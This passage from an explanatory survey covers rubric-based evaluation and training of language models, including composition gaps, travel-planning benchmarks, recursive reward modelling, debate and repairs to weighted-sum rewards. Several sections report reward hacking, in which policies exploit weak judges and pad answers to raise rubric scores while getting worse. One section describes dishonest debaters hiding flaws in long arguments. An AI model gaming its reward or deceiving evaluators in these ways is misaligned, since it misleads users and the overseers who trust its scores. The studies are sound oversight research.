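|---|---|
| The list of milestones lacked a bridging step | 50 |
| The reference answer was faulty | 26 |
| The model failed to combine sufficient milestones | 18 |
| The problem was beyond the model | 5 |
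| A milestone made no sense by itself | 1 |

The two researchers disagreed on 33 of the problems, and a fixed rule assigned those cases to explanations other than a failure to combine. The count of 18 then fell further, because a similar 8-billion-parameter model solved 16 of these problems at least once when given the milestones and answers. Five of the problems also had faulty reference answers.

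One case held up. The correct answer to the problem is an area of 19/4. The model solved both milestones alone in all eight attempts, but when it was given both milestone answers, it still got the area wrong all eight times. Given the same answers, gpt-oss-20b got the area right six times out of eight.

The 50 incomplete lists are the more useful finding for anyone writing a rubric. GPT-5.4 had seen a reference solution to each problem and was instructed to leave no hidden hard steps, yet it often left one out. If a rubric has the same kind of omission, an output can meet every criterion and still not do the job.

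The result also depends on how finely the problem is divided. When another model, Inkling, wrote the milestone lists for 39 of the problems, its lists averaged 7.0 milestones instead of 2.2. gpt-oss-20b solved every milestone for 2 of the 39 problems with Inkling's lists, compared with 35 with the original lists. Eleven problems moved from "every part solved, whole failed" to "a part failed", although the model did no better or worse on the whole problems.

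Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, found a similar gap with historical dates. They counted a fact as known only if the model gave it consistently when they reworded the question, and they checked that the model could answer each sub-question alone. Three models scored 88 to 90 percent on this test of knowledge but failed 0, 12 and 47 percent of questions that combined two facts. The failure rates are based on only 17 to 25 questions per model.

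How the facts had to be combined mattered as much as how many there were. With four facts per question, one model failed 38.5 percent of questions that asked which event came next and 92.9 percent of those that asked it to rank events. Letting the models reason before answering cut failures to between a third and a fifth, which means much of the gap came from answering without reasoning first.

Both studies tested models that solve problems, not evaluators that score the solutions. They matter for evaluators because a step score is often a judgement that one part is right, and the studies show that this can be a weak guide to whether the whole is right.

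### Meeting every constraint in a travel plan

*TravelPlanner* (2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests, each with at least one plan that satisfies every constraint. Eight commonsense constraints apply to every plan; for example, it must include somewhere to sleep and not repeat a restaurant. The request adds hard constraints, such as a budget or a ban on flying. The benchmark reports the share of constraints met and the share of plans that meet all of them.

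In the original tests, GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully correct plan for 0.6 percent of requests when it had to search for the information itself. The first row of the table shows its results when it received the information in advance. The second row shows results for *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a system that divides the planning among several agents.

| System | Commonsense constraints met | Plans meeting all commonsense constraints | Plans meeting every constraint |
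|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 80.6% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| *HiMAP-Travel*, 8B model | 94.6% | 67.0% | 52.7% |

Most of the drop from the first column to the second would be expected with eight chances to fail. If a plan meets each of eight constraints with probability 0.946, and the failures are independent, it meets all eight with probability 0.64. The actual figure for *HiMAP-Travel* is 0.67. GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates varied widely between constraints, and multiplying them gives a predicted rate of about 12 percent, compared with an actual 15.2 percent. The drop matters to a traveller, who needs every constraint met, but it isn't evidence that the parts of a plan interfere with each other.

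The results on individual constraints give better evidence. GPT-4-Turbo did worst on the two constraints that *TravelPlanner* describes as global because a planner has to look ahead to meet them. It stayed within budget in 25 to 37 percent of plans, depending on difficulty, and met hotels' minimum stays in 29 to 37 percent. But it almost always chose a reasonable route between cities.

Scores now depend heavily on the software around the model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, cites a result of about 65 percent for a language model combined with formal verifiers. Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, which collects other groups' results, lists GPT-5-Chat at 38.7 percent when it answers directly and 59.3 percent with the best agent system built on it.

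A second listing, Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner Medium*, gives a score of 93.3 percent for a method called Behavior Forest on requests of medium difficulty. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes tests with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, so a strong new language model doesn't explain the score. The listing doesn't show which of the three produced it, and a third-party table is weak evidence. If the figure is right, a system that handles constraints explicitly can nearly solve that part of the benchmark.

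*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and harder benchmark, tested 15 models on 800 travel requests, 533 of which have a solution. Its database of flights, hotels and attractions is synthetic, so a program can check every plan exactly. The best model, GPT-5.6, invented no flights or hotels on 94.9 percent of tasks, produced a physically possible schedule on 86.3 percent, and met all of the traveller's needs on 50.7 percent. On the solvable requests, 46.2 percent of its plans were right in every respect, compared with a median of 6.6 percent for the 15 models.

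Most of GPT-5.6's losses came from missing needs that a request implied but didn't state. For example, a request might say that the traveller is disabled or is travelling with children, without listing the facilities they need. GPT-5.6 missed at least one such need on 53.7 percent of the tasks where they applied. It failed each of the other checks on at most 13.3 percent.

Qi and colleagues combine the pass rates for their four categories (needs, truthfulness, feasibility and recognising impossible requests) with a geometric mean, so that a high rate in one category can't hide a low rate in another. But the effect is small unless a rate is close to zero. GPT-5.6 scores about 0.80 by that formula, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary mean. Both are far above 0.46, the proportion of solvable requests for which it produced a working plan. Qi and colleagues sensibly use that proportion as their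 headline result.

### Errors in the parts and errors in the rule

A wrong total can come from wrong part scores or from a rule that combines them wrongly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, prove a simple bound that separates the two. They study models that solve small problems, combine the answers into answers for larger problems, and train on the results. Let

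- ε be the probability that at least one part answer is wrong,
- ξ be the probability that the rule gives a wrong result even when every part answer is right, and
- ρ be the probability that the combined answer is wrong.

Then

|ρ − ξ| ≤ ε, and so ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

The proof is that the combined answer can differ from what the rule would give with perfect parts only if some part is wrong, which happens with probability ε. The errors don't have to be independent.

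Adding long numbers in blocks shows what ξ measures. To add 1133 and 2244, a model can add 11 and 22, add 33 and 44, and write the results side by side to get 3377. The same rule fails for 1160 and 2245. Both block sums, 33 and 105, are correct, but the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405 because it ignores the carry.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that combines verdicts on parts into a verdict on the whole. If some part verdict is wrong in 5 percent of plans, and the rule for combining verdicts misjudges 20 percent of plans even when every part verdict is right, the overall error is between 15 and 25 percent. More accurate part verdicts can lower only the 5 percent figure. In the Lyon and Marseille example, a rule that passes any plan with a valid train and a valid hotel has ε = 0 and still misjudges two of the four plans.

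Shin and colleagues found that both kinds of error limited training. In one task, a small model had to find routes through rooms joined by corridors, where joining correct routes always gives a correct longer route. A model that started with 99.4 percent accuracy on single rooms ended with 80.9 percent on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9 percent ended with 19.4 percent. In the addition task, training on the faulty rule improved results at first and then made them worse. Removing every example with a carry between blocks restored progress.

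Filtering works only if someone knows where the rule fails, and it leaves gaps in the training data. In a third task, the models had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string made by joining two shorter ones. The rule compared the longest run in each half and picked the longer, so it missed runs that crossed the join. Filtering removed the wrong labels but left no examples of such runs. Accuracy fell towards zero when a crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in the two halves. An evaluator trained only on cases where part scores add up correctly could similarly fail on cases where they don't.

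### Dividing a judgement that nobody can make alone

Sometimes nobody can read or understand the whole output, so dividing the judgement is the only option. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a general method for this, recursive reward modelling:

1. People judge an agent's work on a task they can evaluate without help. A reward model learns from their judgements, and the agent trains against it.
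2. The trained agent helps people evaluate work on a harder task.
3. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and a new agent trains against it.
4. That agent helps with the next task, and so on.

For a computer chip, one helper might measure its speed in simulation, another calculate how much heat it gives off, and a third look for security flaws. The person would judge the design from their reports. For a novel, helpers might summarise the plot and check the grammar.

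The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that helping with an evaluation is easier than the original task. Leike and colleagues presented a research programme and reported no experiments on the recursive method. The structure has two weaknesses. A helper's mistakes affect the judgements that train the next agent, and separate reports on heat and speed may not reveal that a change that fixes one makes the other worse, unless a helper is assigned to look for such conflicts.

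Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They cut a book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating this until one summary of the whole book remained. Its input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book for context.

People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. The model learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model. For each comparison, a person had to read only the text the model was summarising at that point, either one passage or a group of lower-level summaries, so nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback.

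For the final test, people who had read the books rated summaries of 40 popular titles from 2020 on a scale from 1 to 7. Summaries written by people averaged roughly 6. The best model's summaries got a 6 about 5 percent of the time and a 5 about 15 percent of the time. The method produced some good summaries of whole books from feedback on parts of them, but most were clearly worse than a person's.

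Newer models can read a whole novel at once, so the losses between levels are the more lasting result. Many of the summaries read like lists of events instead of a connected account. Some details also matter only because of what comes later. If a detective story mentions an unlocked window in chapter 2 and the solution in chapter 30 depends on it, the summary of chapter 2 may reasonably leave the window out. The model can't restore it at a higher level, because it no longer sees the original text.

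Each summary in such a chain can be a fair account of its input, so a judge comparing the two will approve it. In the bound, ε is then zero and all the error comes from ξ.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is another way to divide a judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. In recursive debate, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the person to check. This works if an honest debater can find the weak point in a false argument.

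*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments where checking each step fails. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which, and every step looks plausible.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps, all of which have to hold, and exactly one is false. An honest debater who picks a step at random finds the false one 1 time in 100. An evaluator that scores each step separately does no better. Because it can't tell the steps apart, it gives each a score of 0.99, the probability that a randomly chosen step is true. The scores multiply to 0.37, and a sound argument whose steps look equally plausible gets the same score.

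The honest debater could object that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge cannot tell the two cases apart. Rejecting every long argument in which nobody can identify a flaw would mean rejecting many true conclusions.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They give the two debaters different jobs:

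1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses one and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until a person can judge what remains.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it can give every step a probability of 0.99, which leaves the conclusion with a probability of 0.37. To defend the conclusion, the prover has to identify a step where the estimate is wrong. An honest prover that understands the argument can often do this, but a prover that doesn't know which steps are true can't do it reliably.

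The guarantee depends on stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion's probability much. The 100-step chain isn't stable. If every step is true but each is estimated at 0.99, each estimate is only 0.01 too low, which is too little for the prover to demonstrate, but together these errors lower the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0.37. A conclusion that needs only a majority of 20 independent checks to succeed is much more stable, because lowering each check's probability from 1 to 0.99 hardly affects it.

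So the method protects against obfuscated arguments but also rejects some sound ones. A debater can still establish a true claim that has a stable argument, but some true claims may have only fragile ones. The proof also assumes that people judge the smallest claims reliably. Under these conditions, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as its opponent, whereas earlier methods could require vastly more. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that training would produce debaters who play this well. We also don't know how many real arguments are stable.

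### Repairs

#### Scoring pairs of parts

An evaluator can add a score for each pair of parts to the scores for single parts:

S = Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ g_ij(x_i, x_j).

For the Lyon and Marseille plans, giving each train and hotel pair in the same city a score of 1 reproduces every plan's quality exactly. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 for 8 parts to 4,950 for 100, so developers check only the pairs likely to conflict. Qi and colleagues test whether the traveller has time to get between consecutive events on the same day. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 13.3 percent of tasks and the worst model on 93.8 percent, the widest spread of any check in the benchmark.

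Checking every pair of steps can still miss some failures. If the hotel cost 60 euros more, the Lyon trip would exceed its 500-euro limit, even though no two purchases together would cost more than 400 euros. A limit on the total has to be checked separately, across the whole plan.

#### A criterion for coherence

A rubric can include a criterion requiring the parts to fit together, as *PaperGym* does, but if the score is a weighted sum, a plan that fails this criterion can make up the points on others. The alternative is a gate, which sets the whole score to zero when the check fails. Qi and colleagues use gates for travel plans that book nothing, include a made-up hotel or flight, leave out something the traveller named, or schedule most visits outside opening hours.

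Gates suit checks that a program can make exactly, because one mistaken verdict can give a good plan a score of zero. If a language model judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 5 percent of sound plans, a gate gives those plans zero, whereas a criterion with a weight of 0.1 would take off only a tenth of the score. A developer has to weigh the harm of passing an incoherent plan against the harm of failing a good one.

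#### A separate score for the whole

The third repair is to score the whole output as well as its parts, as Han and colleagues do when they combine a coding agent's test result with a rubric. A fault in how the parts fit together then affects the score even if it doesn't show in any single part. This works best where a program can check the result. For a travel plan, the score for the whole may be another language model's overall impression, which can miss the same conflict.

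Adding scores for the parts doesn't necessarily teach a policy to combine them. The milestone study allows a rough comparison of two trained Qwen models, one rewarded only for final answers and the other also for milestones. On a separate set of hard maths problems, accuracy rose by 20.0 points for the first and 18.0 for the second. The second also kept the larger composition gap, 47.2 percent against 43.8. Wang, Ma and colleagues caution that the runs differed in computing and other details, so the comparison doesn't show that milestone rewards do harm.

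Training on whole questions can improve a model's ability to combine facts it already knows. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that link several dates. On four-fact questions where the model knew every fact, its failure rate fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while its knowledge of the separate facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to chains of facts longer than those in the training data.

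## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

The method of combining judges' verdicts made little difference when the judges ranked fixed responses. It can matter much more when a model is trained against the rubric, because the model can change its responses to suit the rubric.

### How a weighted sum rewards easy criteria

Suppose a rubric for the Lyon trip has one essential criterion, a room on both nights, with a weight of 5. It also has four easy criteria with a weight of 2 each: a packing list, a note on the weather, a restaurant tip and a friendly tone. The total weight is 13. A response that meets only the easy criteria scores 8/13, or 0.62, while one that meets only the essential criterion scores 5/13, or 0.38. The easy criteria more than compensate for the essential one, so the plan that fails to provide a room on both nights gets the higher score.

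Reinforcement learning maximises the expected score,

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

where p_k is the probability that the policy meets criterion k. Raising any p_k by 0.1 adds 0.1 × w_k/13, however hard that was to achieve. Finding a room 10 percentage points more often adds 0.04. Raising all four easy criteria from 50 to 90 percent adds 0.25, and a language model can probably do that with a few stock sentences. Training will therefore tend to collect the easy points first.

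A criterion that the policy rarely meets may also give no training signal, as with difficult coding tasks. If the policy finds a room in 10 percent of attempts, no attempt will find one in 43 percent of groups of eight. Within those groups, only the easy criteria can distinguish one attempt from another.

Giving the essential criterion a larger weight helps only in part. With a weight of 15, a response that misses only that criterion scores 8/23, or 0.35. But each easy criterion still adds 2/23, even to a response that has no room.

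### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a policy's score can differ from the score a better judge would give. The team, from the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses against the same rubrics.

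On the untrained model's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects.

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

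| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise is more informative than the level because some criteria gain credit by chance as a policy's responses vary from one check to the next. Some of that credit comes from the judge's ordinary mistakes. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine with the weak judge, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

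The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had stopped. The panel's average medical score rose from 0.25 before training to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36 by the end. On HealthBench, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7 by update 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 31.6 at that point. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy's rubric scores overall, but the policy lost part of that gain in the second half of training.

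#### A warning sign without a second judge

Three frontier models are expensive to consult at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy. It writes ten responses to each question with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer compares how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(response | question) − log p(response | question, rubric)],

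where each log-probability is an average per token. As Δ rises towards zero, the policy writes without the rubric more as it would with it.

In each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 updates of their peak. The training judge's own score gave no reason to stop early. A developer can use Δ to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the policy is exploiting.

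In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. This was about twice the best score from training with the weak judge without the rubric in the instructions. The untrained model could apparently meet most of the criteria when its instructions included them.

#### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The Lyon examples below are invented.

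| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a room on both nights, and the plan has one only for Saturday. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the total cost, and the plan lists prices without adding them up. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the cancellation deadline, and the plan mentions that cancellation is possible. |

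The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training.

Splitting compound criteria would address the first kind of error, but a weighted sum would then give partial credit to plans that don't meet the whole requirement. If "a room on both nights" becomes two criteria, a plan that books only one night earns half the points, although the traveller has nowhere to sleep on the other.

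### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A more accurate judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel compared answers to 500 medical questions from the original model and from the policy trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

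| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

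During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The extra false claims seem to come mostly from making more claims overall.

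The ratings without a rubric are slanted too, because the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it disfavors the kind of answer that the training produced. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

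### The case against the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. The study scored the medical answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two ways, both on HealthBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. None of these were used in training.

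Ordinary training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

#### Testing the reward before training

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum with two alternatives. The first grouped the same criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The second, the study's own ProRubric method, also groups the criteria but rewrites each group.

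| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer can score higher after losing its most important advice if it also names one extra item. Both alternatives give less reward for naming items. But none of the three rewards drops much when the key advice is deleted, so grouping addresses only part of the problem.

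#### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric uses a language model to sort a question's criteria, often 20 to 30 of them, into two to five groups before training. If q_i is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, then group k has the score and weight

s_k = product of the q_i in the group, and W_k = sum of their weights,

and the reward is

R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

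In the Lyon example, suppose one group contains the room, the packing list and the weather note and has a weight of 9, while the other contains the remaining two criteria and has a weight of 4. A plan that lacks only the room now scores 4/13, or 0.31, instead of 0.62.

The incentives change too. Suppose the policy finds a room 10 percent of the time and meets each easy criterion 90 percent of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, the expected reward rises by 0.38 per unit of probability for the room and 0.15 for the packing list. With groups, the rate is

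(W_k / total weight) × the product of the other probabilities in the group,

which gives 0.56 for the room and 0.06 for the packing list. A packing list is now worth little unless the plan also has a room.

In practice, the model that forms the groups rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which states when an answer gets no credit for the group, whatever else the answer contains. For example, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer gets no credit for the emergency group if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

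A high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. In that example, the emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233, while the group on possible causes has 118. An answer that fails to send the patient to hospital could score 0.75.

#### Ruling out other explanations

The study repeated the medical training with one change at a time. Each row is an average over three runs, except the row for the untrained model.

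| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
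| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate. A reweighted rubric that gave no points for formatting or duplicate criteria and took points off for needless tests did no better than the original.

Appropriateness fell with every judge, but by different amounts. The drop was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge.

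To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers released with the rubric collection, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. On HealthBench's detailed criteria, imitation scored 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. Imitation was therefore the best method on these two medical measures combined, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5 percent.

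ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum, and one overall rating from a judge that saw the whole list did just as well. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single rating gave the best training results. The elaborate grouping therefore isn't clearly necessary in medicine.

A penalty for drifting from the original model helped ProRubric more than it helped the weighted sum. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty brought both methods close to the untrained model.

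#### Other subjects

The pattern differed between subjects. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness on four general criteria, such as answering the main question first and leaving out unneeded material. The last two columns show how often each of two judges, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum. These figures exclude ties and inconsistent verdicts.

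| Subject | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, training on a weighted sum improved the answers on every measure in the table. On dialogue tasks, both judges preferred the trained model overall, even though its appropriateness score fell.

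The science results depended heavily on which model was the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost never preferred the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna nearly always did. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges apparently weigh those qualities differently.

In science, too, changing how verdicts were combined was not enough. Grouping the original criteria or giving one overall rating recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Many science criteria require a specific derivation, so just naming a topic does not earn credit. The policy can still raise its score by adding correct material that nobody asked for, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss in science to this.

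### Missing criteria or addition

Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames addition. The evidence for addition is stronger in one respect, because the second study changed the training reward and measured the effect. Mahmoud and colleagues observed results under existing rubrics and ran each setup once. They describe their evidence as correlational and leave experiments with added negative criteria to future work.

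But an experiment in the appendix of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the other diagnosis too. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric: the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They still combined the criteria with a weighted sum, and appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from grouping the original criteria. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its result from 36.8 to 43.1. Some gain was to be expected, because the criterion is close to what the appropriateness test measures, and it isn't part of ProRubric itself. The result still shows that a missing criterion can matter about as much as the rule for combining the others.

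Some tests of aggregation also change other things. ProRubric's failure clauses add conditions that weren't in the original list. A judge that gives one overall rating can penalize rambling even if no criterion mentions it. The cleanest test, which grouped the criteria without changing their wording, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least in medicine. The policy loses no points for harmful behavior that the rubric doesn't cover, and adding up the scores for each criterion rewards it for including more material even as it does harm. Even with the extra criterion, ProRubric remained 11 points below the untrained model on appropriateness.

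Neither study can establish how much worse the answers really became, because models judged them and no physicians compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on the HealthBench consensus criteria about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 measure), but the gap was wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel also matched human experts fairly well on single criteria in a test on answers from older GPT-4 models. These checks support the judges' verdicts on single criteria more than their overall preferences.

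### Gates on essential criteria

A gate addresses compensation most directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria for questions about images into essential and additional ones. The reward is

R = m × (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K),

where each s lies between 0 and 1. The gate m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if the response only partly meets two or more essential criteria. Otherwise m is 1. In the Lyon example, the plan without a room would score 0, and the plan with nothing but the room would keep its 0.38.

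The method also tries to prevent judge errors. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value or the image, so it can't copy the value by mistake or use the image to supply an answer that the response left out.

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and three sets of training data, the method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks. Training only on checks of the final answer gave 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The method has several parts besides the gate, so these gains don't measure the gate's own effect.

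A strict gate can also leave the policy with little to learn from. ProRubric with a single group is an extreme case, because one failure cancels the entire reward. In that setup, about two thirds of the sets of attempts at the same question received identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several groups. A developer would do better to gate only on the few criteria that the policy already meets some of the time.

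### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because the same shortcut earns a high score at every update. Their method ignores a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria each time. It scores all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the results on other sets of questions. The table shows the scores Claude gave on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The first column of figures is the best score during ordinary training, and the others are averages over updates 400 to 600.

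| Model and subject | Best, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, ordinary training at its best point scored higher than the late average with dropout. A developer who can have a stronger judge check the policy now and then would therefore gain more by stopping early, and dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop.

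Dropout also leaves compensation in place. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that it changes the training signal only by a constant factor when averaged over the random choices and before the usual rescaling. It adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. That criterion can be an essential one, so dropout may also weaken a signal needed to train the policy.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria ask for clear language and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. A variant of the method drops similar criteria together, so all three are dropped 50 percent of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that this variant further improved the stronger judge's scores.

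### Balancing the parts of a rubric

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted rubric criteria for chat responses into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training, the total score rose steadily, but the score for communication style stagnated and scores on conciseness criteria fell. They call this pattern intra-rubric reward divergence. The dimensions that improved had much more weight than those that stagnated or declined.

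Their remedy compares the attempts at a question separately in each dimension. For attempt i and dimension d, it calculates

A(i, d) = (r(i, d) − mean of dimension d) / (standard deviation of dimension d),

then averages these values with equal weights.

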